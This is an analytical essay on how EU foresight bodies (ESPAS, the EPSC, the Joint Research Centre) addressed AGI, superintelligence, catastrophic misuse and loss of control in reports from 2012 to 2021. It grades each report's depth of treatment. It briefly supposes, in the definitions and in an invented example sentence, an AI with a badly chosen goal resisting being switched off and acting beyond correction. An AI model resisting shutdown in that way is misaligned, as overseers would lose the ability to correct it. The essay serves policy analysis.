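# EU strategic foresight on artificial intelligence: what ESPAS, the EPSC and the Joint Research Centre said about its long-run prospects

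## The three EU bodies and the question put to their reports

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, rather than the prediction of one, to inform present decisions. Between 2012 and 2022, three European Union bodies used it, or methods close to it, to write about where artificial intelligence (AI) might lead in the long run. The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS) is a network through which the EU institutions jointly publish reports on global trends. The European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC) was the in-house think tank of the President of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the Commission's science and knowledge service. Staff at the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), an EU agency in Paris, wrote several ESPAS reports.

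The question is whether ESPAS, the EPSC and the Joint Research Centre considered in their reports that AI might come to match or far exceed human intellectual ability, or that people might use it to cause a catastrophe, and if so, how thoroughly they explored either possibility.

### ESPAS and the EUISS

The idea for ESPAS came from James Elles, a British member of the European Parliament. In May 2006, while steering the EU's 2007 budget through Parliament, he complained of "a strong sense of complacency" in a planning document that did not specifically mention the rapid rise of China and India. Elles told the story of the project in an issue of *bepa monthly brief*, the newsletter of the Commission's policy advisers, devoted to ESPAS (Missiroli, 2011). His model was the US National Intelligence Council, which had been writing reports on global trends for incoming presidents since 1996, and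 he wanted the EU to have a similar capacity of its own. Réchard (2020), in a briefing for the Parliament's research service, also presents ESPAS's work as a transfer of the American exercise to a European setting.

Elles proposed a pilot project in the 2010 EU budget. Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, approved it and left the Commission to carry it out. On 14 December 2010 the Commission signed a contract with the EUISS for two reports, and ESPAS formally began. Its aim was to get the policy planning staffs of the existing institutions to work together regularly, without creating a new institution. A second stage followed under the 2012 budget, and in October 2013 Parliament recommended that the work continue after that money ran out, according to the ESPAS website. From then on a steering group of senior officials ran the network. The head of the EPSC chaired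 the group, and Parliament provided the secretariat.

ESPAS wrote for a few senior readers. The budget text reproduced in its *Global Trends to 2030* (2015) required it to submit a report to the incoming Presidents of the EU institutions on the challenges and options for 2014 to 2019. EU leadership changes every five years, so the report was due when new office-holders choose their priorities.

Officials supervised these reports, but outside researchers did much of the writing. The EUISS produced the first in 2012. In 2013 the Centre for European Policy Studies wrote on the economy, RAND Europe on society, and FRIDE and Chatham House together on governance and power. The 2015 report drew on all four texts. The next report, *Global Trends to 2030* (Gaub, 2019), has the same main title as the 2015 one. Its lead author was the EUISS's deputy director, who worked on foresight, geopolitics, the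 Middle East and North Africa. The report describes a year of consultation and review with the institutions, think tanks and academics.

The EUISS is two decades older than ESPAS. It opened in Paris in 1990 as the institute of the Western European Union, a defence organisation that the EU later absorbed, and became an EU agency in 2002. It supplies analysis for the EU's foreign, security and defence policy, and its founding text guarantees its intellectual independence.

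ESPAS reports had no official force. The network rests on voluntary cooperation between administrations, and the 2015 and 2019 reports both carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, do not bind the participating institutions and may not be attributed to them. The reports' statements about AI are therefore evidence of what the authors, after much consultation, thought worth putting before Europe's leaders, but weak evidence of the official views of the Commission or Parliament.

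### The EPSC

The EPSC began as the Forward Studies Unit, also known in Brussels as the *cellule de prospective*. Commission President Jacques Delors set it up in 1989 as a small group of officials who reported to him on the long-term prospects of European integration. Romano Prodi turned it into the Group of Policy Advisers in 2000. José Manuel Barroso, who took office in 2004, turned that into the Bureau of European Policy Advisers (BEPA), which handled the grant that paid the EUISS for the first ESPAS work. Jean-Claude Juncker replaced BEPA with the EPSC in November 2014. Under his successor, Ursula von der Leyen, the EPSC became IDEA, short for Inspire, Debate, Engage and Accelerate Action.

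Accounts differ on whether this last change was a renaming or an abolition. In the opinion piece *Long-term EU thinking*, Merritt, a former *Financial Times* correspondent, writes that von der Leyen scrapped the centre for reasons "never satisfactorily explained". He credits the centre with incisive and forthright analysis and doubts that IDEA has lived up to its name.

The EPSC worked directly under the President's authority. Its advisers and policy analysts served him and the College of Commissioners, in which all the commissioners take decisions together. They advised on both immediate initiatives and longer-term questions, according to EU Monitor's *European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC)*. The founding text, the European Commission's *Communication … European Political Strategy Centre. Mission, Tasks and Organisation Chart* (2014), organised them into six teams: economic, social affairs,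 sustainable development, foreign affairs, institutional, and outreach and communication. None of the six had technology in its name. The European Commission's press release *Commission appoints new Deputy Head of the European Political Strategy Centre* (2017) gives the centre's mission as "to innovate and disrupt" and its horizon as 2025 and beyond. The EPSC could not propose laws itself, and its influence came from its access to the President, who could propose them.

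Ann Mettler led the EPSC from 2014 to 2019. She also chaired ESPAS, according to The Conference Board's profile *Ann Mettler*. She wrote the foreword to the 2019 ESPAS report, the EPSC's foresight team worked on the report alongside Parliament's, and the EPSC's graphic designer laid it out. Because of this overlap, any agreement between ESPAS and the EPSC about AI is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

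### The Joint Research Centre

The JRC is by far the oldest of the three bodies and the most scientific. It was created in 1957 under the Euratom Treaty, which set up European cooperation on nuclear energy. It still does nuclear research, but now describes its expertise as covering almost all EU policy areas (Joint Research Centre, 2024). Its headquarters are in Brussels, and it has other sites in Ispra, Seville, Karlsruhe, Geel and Petten.

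On 15 April 1994 the Commission and the Spanish government signed an agreement to set up the JRC's Institute for Prospective Technological Studies in Seville, which was to study and monitor developments in science and technology and assess options for research policy (CORDIS 1994). Scapolo's (2015) slides on the history of foresight at the JRC list early technology studies for the *cellule de prospective*, a forerunner of the EPSC, and later ones on ambient intelligence and sustainable manufacturing. The JRC has since added a Competence Centre on Foresight. According to the European Commission's Knowledge for Policy site, the centre's tasks include early warning of developments that might matter greatly to the EU and that policymakers have not yet noticed or dealt with properly.

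The JRC is a department of the Commission, and its scientists write for the Commission's policy departments. The European Commission's *Joint Research Centre* page describes their advice as independent and names anticipation as one of the JRC's core strengths. Like the EPSC's advice, it is not policy. Its weight comes from the research behind it, so the evidence in a JRC text on AI warrants closer scrutiny than the evidence in a think-tank note.

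### What foresight is, and how it differs from forecasting

All three bodies distinguish foresight from prediction. The Joint Research Centre's *What is strategic foresight?* defines it as "a systematic and collaborative way of analysing different possible futures". The EPSC found it had no easy guide to the subject, or "foresight for dummies" as its foresight adviser put it, so it published *Strategic Foresight Primer* (Wilkinson, 2017). The primer compares forecasting and foresight through pairs of examples. In one pair, a forecaster uses past data to project how many jobs industrial robots will eliminate, while someone doing foresight asks whether and when new jobs in the digital economy will outnumber those lost. The forecaster wants an accurate number, but the second question has several plausible answers, and a government might prepare for more than one.

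A *trend* is an observable change that analysts expect to continue in a known direction, such as a yearly rise in the number of robots at work. A *megatrend* is a large, slow, measurable development that a foresight report treats as nearly impossible to change within the period it covers. The spread of automation through the whole economy might qualify. Gaub compares megatrends to a slow-moving glacier and adds that the longer the trail of data behind one, the more reliable it is. A form of AI that nobody has built yet has no such trail, so if a foresight report includes it at all, it will probably have to use one of the other methods.

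One of these is *horizon scanning*, a continuous search for *weak signals*, which are early, faint indications of a development that may become important. A single small factory that runs overnight with no staff could be one. Scanning can also filter these signals out. In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions over several rounds until their views converge, and Wilkinson warns that this push towards consensus can lose the outliers.

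A *wild card* is an event that is judged unlikely but would have very large effects, such as a software fault that stops most of the world's robots in the same week. Wild cards do sometimes happen. ESPAS's 2015 report listed a major pandemic among its possible "negative game-changers", and the coronavirus pandemic began about five years later.

*Scenarios* are alternative stories about how the future might unfold. One could describe a Europe where robots displace workers faster than new jobs appear, and another a Europe short of workers despite the robots. Wilkinson recommends two or three stories, which are enough to challenge readers' assumptions but few enough to remember. She advises against sets in which one future is all good and another all bad, because "no one learns anything in Heaven and nobody wants to visit Hell". In her method, nobody assigns the scenarios probabilities or picks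 a favourite.

It is fair to judge these documents by which possibilities they presented, but unfair to judge them by whether they correctly predicted the course of AI, since foresight does not claim to predict. ESPAS set much the same standard for itself in 2015, when it argued that foresight exercises are useful because they force issues into the open and invite policymakers to address them.

### The possibilities in question

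*Narrow AI* performs one task or a few related tasks, such as playing chess or looking for tumours in scans. Most AI in use during the 2010s was of this kind.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at about human level. Some writers define it by the tasks people do for pay, and others by whether a system can learn an unfamiliar task about as well as a person can. Documents that discuss "human-level" or "strong" AI in this sense are also discussing AGI.

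*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. People who take the idea seriously often expect AGI to lead to it. They argue that a machine as good as a human researcher could help design a better machine, which could then help design the next.

The other two terms refer to kinds of harm. *Catastrophic misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or lasting tyranny. A small group might use AI to design a pathogen, or a regime might use it to watch and police a population so closely that nobody could ever remove the regime. In these cases the AI does what its users want. *Loss of control* is harm from AI systems that act against human intentions and that people can no longer correct, and it can happen even if nobody wants the harm. Neither danger strictly requires superintelligence, and a narrow system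 might be enough for some kinds of misuse.

Many common worries about AI fall outside these definitions, including unemployment, biased decisions, loss of privacy, and Europe's lag behind the United States and China. These may well deserve attention, but discussing them does not count as considering a catastrophe. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance count as catastrophic misuse only where a document describes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting tyranny.

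### Five degrees of treatment

Every document discussed below is judged on a five-level scale by its degree of treatment, meaning how far it goes with a possibility. This is a better measure than a count of mentions, which would treat a passing reference to superintelligence the same as a chapter on it. The example sentences in the table are invented, and all of them concern loss of control.

| Degree | What it requires | Invented example |
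|---|---|---|
| Absent | The text may discuss AI but leaves the possibility out | "AI will make European factories more productive." |
| Named | The possibility appears, with nothing on how it might come about | "Some scientists fear losing control of very advanced AI." |
| Explained | The text gives a mechanism | "A system with a badly chosen goal might resist being switched off, since it could not reach the goal afterwards." |
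| Assessed | The text gives a view on how likely it is, or when it might happen | "We think this unlikely before 2040 but cannot rule it out by 2060." |
| Acted on | A recommendation follows | "The Commission should fund research on keeping advanced AI correctable." |

A paper can reach different levels for different possibilities. It can also skip a level, for instance by recommending research into a danger without estimating how likely the danger is. That still counts as acted on, although a careful reader would want to know what the recommendation is based on. A sceptical paper can also get a high grade. One that examines AGI and concludes, with reasons, that it is at least a century away has assessed it, whereas one that calls it science fiction without examining it further has only named it.

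Wilkinson's primer contains an objection to grading documents at all. She writes that foresight is "not a report" but a learning process, and that its value lies in the conversations among the people who take part. Officials may well have discussed superintelligence in an ESPAS workshop and then left it out of the text, and a reader would have no way to tell. The objection has less force for ESPAS than for a workshop exercise, because ESPAS was asked in its budget to write a report for incoming Presidents, most of whom had not taken part in the discussions. Still, a grade of "absent" describes only the document, which may leave out some of what was considered in preparing it.

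## The first ESPAS trend reports, 2012 to 2015: AI as one digital technology among many

AI was a minor subject in ESPAS's first years. The 2012 report concentrated on citizens and the internet, and the 2015 report listed AI among many digital and biological technologies. Both reports did discuss robots and automated weapons, and the 2015 report gave a date for a forecast about autonomous machines.

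### The 2012 report: citizens and the internet

The EUISS's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) drew on 12 research papers covering seven world regions and six subjects: climate change and natural resources, energy, information technology, economic development, migration and disarmament. The researchers reviewed existing forecasts and tried to fill the gaps in them. During 2011 they took their preliminary findings to conferences in Cairo, Pretoria, Washington, Beijing, São Paulo, Moscow, Ankara and New Delhi. They also held small discussion groups in nine countries with students, activists and other people aged 20 to 30.

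ESPAS's *Pilot Project*, an annex to a draft report, describes the result as centred on citizens' rights, demands and expectations rather than on relations between states. The long discussion of the internet is likewise mostly about what connected people might do with it, such as checking facts, sharing news and organising protests. Neither that discussion nor the executive summary mentions AI. The closest they come is a remark on automatic translation and a worry that companies like Google will show people only what matches their interests.

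The report predicted that some states would use digital technology to improve their surveillance, spread propaganda and "pacify populations with digital entertainment". But it expected users to find ways around the controls, because the internet is decentralised, and suggested that oppressive regimes might end up weaker. It did not consider that software might one day do the surveillance. A government with such software would need far fewer people to monitor a population, which would make the report's optimism harder to justify.

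One footnote uses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to predict that almost everyone will be able to afford a computing device by 2030, but not to examine what those devices might be able to do. The executive summary gives alternative energy and biotechnology as examples of new technologies that deserve deeper study.

In a chapter on security, EUISS researchers expected armies to use more robots. They worried that leaders who can send machines instead of soldiers may find it easier to go to war, because casualties are politically damaging. This is plausible, but they do not say how much harm could result, and elsewhere they call wars among great powers "highly unlikely", so the passage does not amount to a warning about catastrophic misuse.

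### The 2013 studies and what became of them

The three think-tank studies of 2013 were *The Global Economy in 2030* by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), *Europe's Societal Challenges* by RAND Europe, and *Empowering Europe's Future* by FRIDE and Chatham House. None had technology as its main subject. The Inter-American Dialogue's catalogue entry for the RAND study lists its themes as income equality and the middle class, population growth and ageing, employment, migration, and the potential of "connected societies" to empower individuals.

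The 2015 report drew on these 2013 studies, the 2012 report, discussions at ESPAS's conferences and a wider review of published work. According to its footnotes, CEPS supplied many of the economic projections, RAND much of the material on inequality and migration, and FRIDE and Chatham House some of the material on defence and nuclear weapons. But the chapter on technology cites none of the four earlier reports, and the rest of the text does not cite them for any statement about AI, robots or autonomous weapons.

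For technology, the report relies mainly on consultancies, companies and industry groups, including McKinsey, Deloitte, Roland Berger and the European Internet Foundation. Some of these had a commercial interest in the futures they described. The report's estimate that connected devices could bring in about $14 trillion between 2013 and 2022 comes from Cisco, which sells networking equipment.

### The technology trend in the 2015 report

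The third of the report's five trends is "a transformative industrial and technological revolution". As with most of the other trends, the report sorts its contents by degree of certainty.

| Category | Entries under the technology trend |
|---|---|
| Projections | New industrial, biological, communication and digital processes transform societies; technological change speeds up; autonomous decision-making "will rapidly rise"; Europe and the United States keep their lead in science |
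| Uncertainties | How fast different technologies will converge; how people will react to them |
| Wild cards | Breakthroughs in life expectancy; a major cyber-war; ethical, religious or social backlashes that affect world stability |

Autonomous decision-making, the entry closest to AI, is among the projections. This category was for developments at least largely determined by what already exists, and the paper gave new technologies as an example. It therefore treated the spread of automated decisions as close to settled. It did not include an uncertainty about how capable the systems might become, or a wild card in which AI advanced much faster than expected, although it had described wild cards as a way to "promote creative thinking".

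The chapter then lists eleven entries for technologies that should develop "on a massive scale" by 2030, including cloud computing, sensors, 3D printing and synthetic biology. AI shares the ninth entry with robots and nanotechnology. According to the chapter, these together should replace people in repetitive production and even in household services. By around 2025, "autonomous and even self-teaching algorithms" would let vehicles, small drones and humanoid robots operate on their own.

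The report discusses self-driving vehicles in the most detail. It says they could reduce road deaths, of which the EU had 26,000 in 2013, and ease congestion, which cost an estimated 1.5% of GDP. They could also allow children and older people who cannot drive to travel alone. The report's overview describes AI as one of the new tools for managing uncertainty and complexity.

The section "Human-technology fusion" suggests that technology may raise people's intellectual as well as physical abilities, by stimulating the brain's capacities, through genetic choices or by other means. Over time, this could strain relations between people transformed in this way and everyone else. The chapter has no corresponding passage on machines that become more intelligent than people.

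### Lost jobs

The report treats unemployment as by far the most serious danger from automation. It calls mass unemployment linked to new technologies "perfectly plausible", and says the last industrial revolution eliminated almost 40% of jobs, with social effects that lasted for decades. It also predicts new monopolies and a new distribution of wealth, which it says would require political responses as bold as Bismarck's social insurance in Germany or Theodore Roosevelt's action against monopolies in the United States. Its remedies include better education, redistributive taxation and wider access to technology.

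This warning fits poorly with the report's own economic projections. They show EU unemployment falling to about 6.1% by 2030, as 6.5 million new jobs appear and the labour force shrinks, and the economy growing by only 1.2% to 1.5% a year. A footnote acknowledges that most economists assumed productivity would rise in a straight line, whereas technology experts were far more optimistic about growth. The report does not work out what would follow if the technology experts were right, so its economic chapters barely reflect the revolution described in its technology chapter.

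### How the 2025 forecast turned out

Unlike most of the report, the sentence about 2025 is a dated forecast, so readers can check it. It was roughly right about vehicles. By 2025 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, though only within limited service areas. Almost all privately owned cars still needed an attentive driver. Small drones could also fly some missions without a pilot.

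The forecast for humanoid robots was too early. In 2025 and 2026 companies were trying them out in factories and warehouses, and some of the robots could do particular jobs without a human operator, but they were still far from common in ordinary workplaces or homes. A lenient reader could count the forecast as a success, because it was only that algorithms would "enable" such machines by 2025, with the massive scale coming sometime before 2030.

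The larger mistake was about the kind of work AI would do. The eleven entries associated AI with repetitive physical tasks and expressed most concern about unskilled workers. By 2025 the most widely used new AI systems were language models, which write prose and software and answer questions across many subjects. Nothing in the entries suggested that one system could have so many uses, which is the feature that makes AGI easier to imagine.

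### Autonomous weapons and an imagined conflict

Citing a US Air Force study, the authors predicted that autonomous systems would "probably be the most decisive factor" in the development of military technology. They thought robots would reduce direct human involvement in American combat, widening the gap between the United States and its allies in their willingness to use force. They also noted that several countries outside NATO were developing remote-controlled weapons, which "could lower the threshold" for conflict. This resembles the 2012 argument about robots and the decision to go to war.

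They propose nothing to deal with autonomous weapons, although in the same discussion of military technology they write that countries will probably need to negotiate an agreement on weapons in space before 2030.

The most ominous reference to AI is in "Space News 2030", a one-page box of fiction written as if from 2030. It describes asteroid mining, moon tourism and satellites that forecast air quality a month ahead. It also reports that secure satellite communications have helped to guide autonomous vehicles and resolve a "cyber-crime crisis in 2024-25". It ends by saying that problems with big data and "independent decision algorithms" have opened a new chapter in "non-conventional asymmetric conflicts", meaning irregular conflicts between sides of very unequal strength.

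The box does not explain who is using the algorithms, against whom, or how much damage they do, so the problem might be deliberate attacks or systems that make bad decisions by themselves. The report's analytical chapters do not develop the idea.

### The catastrophes that did make the list

AI is not on either of the report's two lists of possible "negative game-changers". The four in the executive summary are a massive financial and monetary crisis, a major pandemic, a large-scale energy crisis and a conflict in the Asia-Pacific region. A longer list in a box later in the report adds others, including a large-scale cyber-attack, a climate crisis, nuclear war and a currency war between China and the United States.

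The report explains how dozens of nuclear strikes could cool the climate, damage the ozone layer and reduce rainfall, leading to famine. It also describes a pandemic scenario in which a mutated bird flu spreads between people and at first kills half of those infected, while a vaccine takes five to six months to produce in quantity. It then traces the effects on hospitals, transport and banks. The report could have described just as briefly how an AI system might cause harm on a similar scale, even if it had then called the danger remote.

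The chapters on the three "revolutions", which turn from global trends to Europe's choices, do not fill the gap. They cover digital markets, research funding, skills, privacy, inequality, democracy and defence. One opens with a line from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wanted a code of ethics to stop humanity's new technological power from "bringing disaster upon mankind", but that chapter is about inequality.

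The 2015 report does not discuss AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. Nor does it cover catastrophic misuse of AI, since neither the passages on weapons nor "Space News 2030" describes mass death or lasting tyranny. It does assess the autonomy of narrow AI and gives a date for it. It also makes recommendations in response to possible job losses, which suggests that ESPAS was willing to propose policy on a technological danger when it recognised one.

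These grades are limited evidence of what Europe's experts believed. A synthesis like this can show which ideas appeared in the sources it relied on and were kept when that material was condensed into about 80 pages, but not how likely those ideas were. Agreement between sources is also weak support when they draw on one another, as the 2015 report drew on the 2012 one. The format still allowed for discussion of superintelligence, which ESPAS covered briefly in its 2019 report.

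## The 2019 ESPAS report and its 2021 review: superintelligence in one clause

Superintelligence appears once in ESPAS's third trend report (2019), in a list of things that could go wrong by 2030 if Europe fails to act. The report neither explains the claim nor cites a source for it, and none of its questions for decision-makers addresses it. Most of the AI material in the report and its 2021 update concerns jobs, ethical rules and competition with the United States and China.

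### Megatrends, catalysts and game-changers

The report, subtitled *Challenges and Choices for Europe*, came out in April 2019, a month before the European elections. Noonan (2019), writing for the European Parliament's research service, credits the text to Gaub, with input from other parts of the network, whereas the 2015 report condensed several earlier studies.

Gaub sorts future developments by speed. Megatrends take a decade or more, while "catalysts" unfold over six months to five years and can speed up or slow down other trends. "Game-changers" are decisions that people still have to take, so she phrases them as questions, such as "How do we save the planet?"

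| Category | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Megatrends | Climate change, population, cities, economic growth, energy, connectivity, geopolitics |
| Catalysts | Trade, food and water, warfare, terrorism, technology, migration, populism |
| Game-changers | Climate, ageing, new technologies, Europe's place in the world, conflict, democracy, equality |

Gaub writes that technology affects almost everything else, but she classes it as a catalyst because it moves faster than a megatrend. She follows catalysts only as far as 2025, so the technology chapter looks about six years ahead in a report about 2030. A form of AI that might arrive in 2028 or 2029 falls outside that period.

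The design also lacks the wild cards of the 2015 report. Gaub reprints the "futures cone" diagram, which separates probable futures from plausible and merely possible ones, but does not sort her own material that way. An unlikely development with enormous effects therefore had no obvious place except in the two short scenarios at the end, which describe what happens if Europe does or does not act.

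In her introduction, Gaub invites readers who are short of time to skip to the game-changers, and those with even less time to go straight to the scenarios. A commissioner who went straight to the scenarios would have come across the word "superintelligence" without any preparation, and the rest of the report provides little background on it.

### Airports, data and "killer robots"

AI first appears in the foreword, where Ann Mettler, the head of the EPSC, lists it among the technologies in which Europeans lag behind China and the United States. In the chapter on connectivity, Gaub expects AI to make airports faster and smoother, but notes that most AI systems will need large amounts of data, which makes many Europeans uncomfortable. In the chapter on geopolitics, she treats leadership in new technologies as a source of national power and again finds Europe behind.

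The warfare chapter is more sceptical about technology. Citing her own study of past forecasts, Gaub argues that people who forecast wars tend to overestimate technological progress and underestimate how deadly fairly simple weapons can be. Future attacks on Europe might involve unmanned aircraft and "killer robots", she writes, but "there are other more pressing threats". These are attacks that Europeans may not immediately recognise as attacks, such as infiltration, cyber-attacks and the manipulation of media and politics.

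This is a sensible correction to the habit of picturing every future war as a contest between machines. It also sets priorities without estimating how many people autonomous weapons might kill or how soon armies might have them. The chapter does not discuss whether AI could make the more pressing attacks cheaper or more effective. The technology chapter comes closer, listing disinformation and "totalitarian control", along with warfare, among the uses of machines that Europe should try to prevent by setting ethical standards.

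### Machines that "rival" human intelligence

The technology chapter highlights the sentence "Machine intelligence is beginning to rival human intelligence." Gaub adds that this will happen within a few years, because she expects innovation in connected devices, AI, advanced robotics, wearable devices and 3D printing. Only two of these five technologies have much to do with intelligence. The sentence has no endnote, and the chapter's next endnote cites a paper on the geopolitics of 5G mobile networks.

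She does not specify which human abilities she means. By 2019, AI had already beaten the best human Go players and could match people on some image recognition tests, so the sentence is true if she means particular tasks. If she means human ability in general, she is claiming at most that AGI was approaching. The narrower meaning seems more likely, because she moves straight on to the size of the digital market and the future of jobs.

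Later in the chapter, Gaub writes that robotics will replace jobs, but that this does not mean the world is heading for a time when "robots dominate humans". She gives no argument for rejecting that prospect and refers readers to the section on managing new technologies, which does not discuss domination.

The statement is right as far as it goes, since machines could take a great many jobs without ruling anyone. But people who fear losing control of AI usually base their argument on badly chosen goals rather than lost jobs, and Gaub's denial does not refute that argument.

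### Four ways to count lost jobs

Gaub expects machines to replace people in repetitive and mechanical work rather than take over whole labour markets. She expects drivers, mail sorters and telephone operators to be among the worst affected. She thinks the change will be gradual and that new jobs will appear.

To show how widely experts differed, she reprints an EPSC table of automation studies. It begins with a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, and also includes studies by the OECD and the consultancy McKinsey. The other two entries cover industrial robots, with Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studying the United States and the Brussels think tank Bruegel studying Europe.

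| Study | What it examined | Main result in the EPSC table |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 702 occupations in the United States | 47% of employment at risk |
| OECD | Tasks, including differences between jobs with the same name | 14% of jobs highly automatable, or about 66 million |
| McKinsey | Over 2,000 activities within 800 occupations, in 46 countries | Up to 30% of working hours automatable by 2030, but under 5% of occupations entirely |
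| Bruegel | Industrial robots in six EU countries | One more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points |

The gap between 47% and 14% comes largely from the unit of analysis. Suppose one bookkeeper types in invoices all day and another spends half the week advising clients. Frey and Osborne assign a risk to the occupation, so both bookkeepers get the same score. The OECD looks at what each of them does and finds the second much harder to replace. Many jobs include some work like the second bookkeeper's advising, so the OECD's total is lower.

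None of these figures is a forecast of unemployment. The first two measure how many jobs machines could do, whether or not employers find it worthwhile to use them. McKinsey's estimate is the only one in the table with a date. Bruegel estimated the effect of an extra robot, not how many robots there will be.

All these studies also start from the work people do now and leave open whether machines could learn the new jobs as well. Gaub's optimism depends on the answer, because she recommends lifelong learning so that people can rely on "those skills machines do not have". This is good advice if AI remains narrow, but with AGI, a worker might retrain for two years and find that a machine had learned the new job in the meantime.

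Gaub's sources for her reassurances are weak. She supports the claim that the vast majority of future jobs do not exist yet with a *Huffington Post* article about an estimate from the computer company Dell. She supports the claim that change will be gradual with a 2015 World Economic Forum survey in which more than 800 technology executives and experts were asked when various technologies would reach a "tipping point". The survey did not study the pace of job losses.

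Gaub also reprints the survey's results as a timeline of 21 tipping points, 20 of which fall between 2021 and 2027. In the timeline, AI reaches white-collar jobs in 2025, and driverless cars and the use of AI in decision-making follow in 2026. If so many technologies did pass a tipping point within seven years, the effect on work might not be gradual at all, so the survey arguably counts against the claim it is meant to support.

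### The scenario of inaction

The two scenarios describe Europe in 2030. Gaub presents them as extremes, and expects the real future to lie somewhere in between.

The scenario of inaction covers technology in one four-sentence paragraph. The paragraph begins with unregulated advances that have "unintended consequences", then gives three examples in a single sentence: military robots kill indiscriminately, "the unchecked evolution of superintelligence replaces human intelligence", and people abuse big data to undermine democracies "and even free will". Jobs then disappear without new ones to replace them, and Europe falls behind China in innovation.

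The clause about superintelligence takes its date from the scenario's 2030 setting. Gaub does not claim that superintelligence is likely by then, so the clause is not an assessment of when it might arrive. Read literally, it describes a superintelligence that by 2030 has been developing without restraint and has taken the place of human intelligence. Most AI researchers surveyed in the 2010s expected to wait decades even for human-level AI, but Gaub does not remark on how early 2030 would be or explain what superintelligence is.

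The meaning of "replaces" is unclear. It could mean that machines do the mental work that employers now pay people to do, but the next sentence deals with lost jobs separately. It could mean that people stop making the important decisions, either because they hand them over to machines or because they can no longer prevent machines from making them. This reading fits best with the other scenario, in which humans "steer" AI. It could also mean that humanity dies out, but nothing in the paragraph suggests that Gaub intended this.

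Each possibility calls for a different policy. If superintelligence takes over paid work, governments might respond with taxes and a basic income. If people hand over decisions too readily, laws could require a human to make them. If nobody can correct the system any longer, only measures taken before it was built would help.

The word "unchecked" in the clause, together with "unregulated" two lines earlier, implies that the outcome depends on a lack of rules. However, the paragraph gives no argument that this outcome could happen. It does not explain how AI would become superintelligent, why it would displace people instead of serving them, or which checks would have prevented it.

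The paragraph has no endnotes, although the scenario's passages on climate change and ageing each have one. Elsewhere in the report, Gaub cites Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), which discusses at length how superintelligence might arise and what might follow. She uses it only to support her list of the occupations that automation would hit hardest, citing page 122.

Superintelligence therefore gets the grade "named". Loss of control gets the same grade, but only on a generous reading. The text refers to unintended consequences and unchecked evolution, which suggests that people have lost control, but it does not say that they cannot regain it.

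The examples on either side come close to the definition of catastrophic misuse but do not meet it, though one more sentence could have been enough. The robots kill indiscriminately, but Gaub describes the killing as unintended and does not indicate whether the victims number in the dozens or the millions. The abuse of data to undermine democracy and free will could end in lasting tyranny, but she does not suggest that it would last.

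The two-scenario format made it difficult to treat superintelligence more fully. Gaub's scenarios are very close to the all-good and all-bad pair that Wilkinson's primer had advised against. In the one where Europe fails to act, the climate, public health, the labour market, democracy and AI all go wrong together. Neither scenario shows what would happen if Europe cut its emissions and improved its schools while a company elsewhere built a superintelligence. That combination would be among the most useful for anyone interested in advanced AI to think through, because Europe's success in other areas might do little to stop such a company.

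### Seven questions about new technologies

The game-changer "How do we manage new technologies?" is the natural place to propose checks if the danger comes from a lack of them. Gaub begins it by observing that, for some people, technological progress raises a mainly philosophical question about what it means to be human in the age of AI, and she cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari in an endnote. She then turns to economics and geopolitics, because Europe is "still playing catch up".

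Seven questions for policymakers follow. They ask whether Europe wants to

- shape digital ethics and offer its own system of regulation;
- "invest, de-regulate, anticipate, and legislate";
- develop a strategy for the social and economic effects of digital innovation;
- retrain people whose jobs are at risk;
- counter technologies that undermine democracy and human rights;
- teach people to handle the flood of information and assistance;
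- prepare individuals and society for "hyper-progress".

The fourth question addresses the scenario's job losses and the fifth addresses its abuse of big data. None addresses superintelligence. "Hyper-progress" is the nearest term, but Gaub does not define it and asks only whether Europeans are ready for very fast progress, not whether anyone should restrain it. The second question recommends both deregulation and legislation without specifying what either would apply to, although the harm in the scenario comes from unregulated technology.

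The section on climate change shows what a fuller answer could have looked like. Gaub thinks climate change could at worst end humankind, so she discusses investment in research, the choice of energy sources and the countries whose cooperation Europe would need, including China, India, Brazil and Indonesia. Controlling superintelligence would probably also require agreement with the United States and China, which she says lead in new technologies, but the section on technology describes them only as competitors.

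### The scenario of action

In the better of Gaub's two scenarios for 2030, AI and big data improve people's lives. AI does the repetitive jobs, while people stay in charge of the main ones. The two scenarios are fairly similar on technology.

| Subject | If Europe does not act | If Europe acts |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Military robots kill indiscriminately | An international agreement keeps lethal decisions in human hands |
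| Intelligence | Superintelligence replaces human intelligence | Humans steer AI to support their own well-being |
| Data | People abuse big data to undermine democracy | Big data improves lives |
| Jobs | Jobs disappear without replacement | Training and education ease the change and create new jobs |

For weapons and jobs, the scenario explains how Europe gets from the bad outcome to the good one. The agreement on weapons resembles a proposal by the UN Secretary-General, and an endnote cites the page of the UN's disarmament agenda that contains the proposal. For jobs, the scenario describes training and a permanent foresight unit that anticipates automation. For superintelligence, it states only that humans "now steer" AI, without explaining how they came to do so.

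It is also unclear whether superintelligence exists in this future. Perhaps nobody built it, or perhaps somebody did and people learned to control it. A government that wanted the first outcome might support an international ban, while one that wanted the second would need to fund research on controlling very capable systems. Gaub recommends neither policy, and neither outcome appears in the report.

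### The 2021 review

ESPAS published an update in November 2021, halfway to its next report. In the *ESPAS Global Trends Mid-Term Report*, Gaub (2021) reviewed how the trends had moved, what had surprised her, and which weak signals deserved attention. She kept the 2030 horizon.

In the review she calls technology "the biggest pandemic winner". She says that the coronavirus had brought the shift to digital services forward by up to seven years and that AI had made "major progress", for example in modelling the pandemic, tracing infections and helping with diagnosis. She adds that 60 countries had national AI strategies by the middle of 2020. These facts concern the spread and use of AI and leave out changes in its abilities. The review does not mention GPT-3, a language model released in 2020 by the American company OpenAI, which could write passable prose on almost any subject and attempt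 many tasks without special training for each. For a reader wondering about AGI, its release was probably the most important AI news since the 2019 report.

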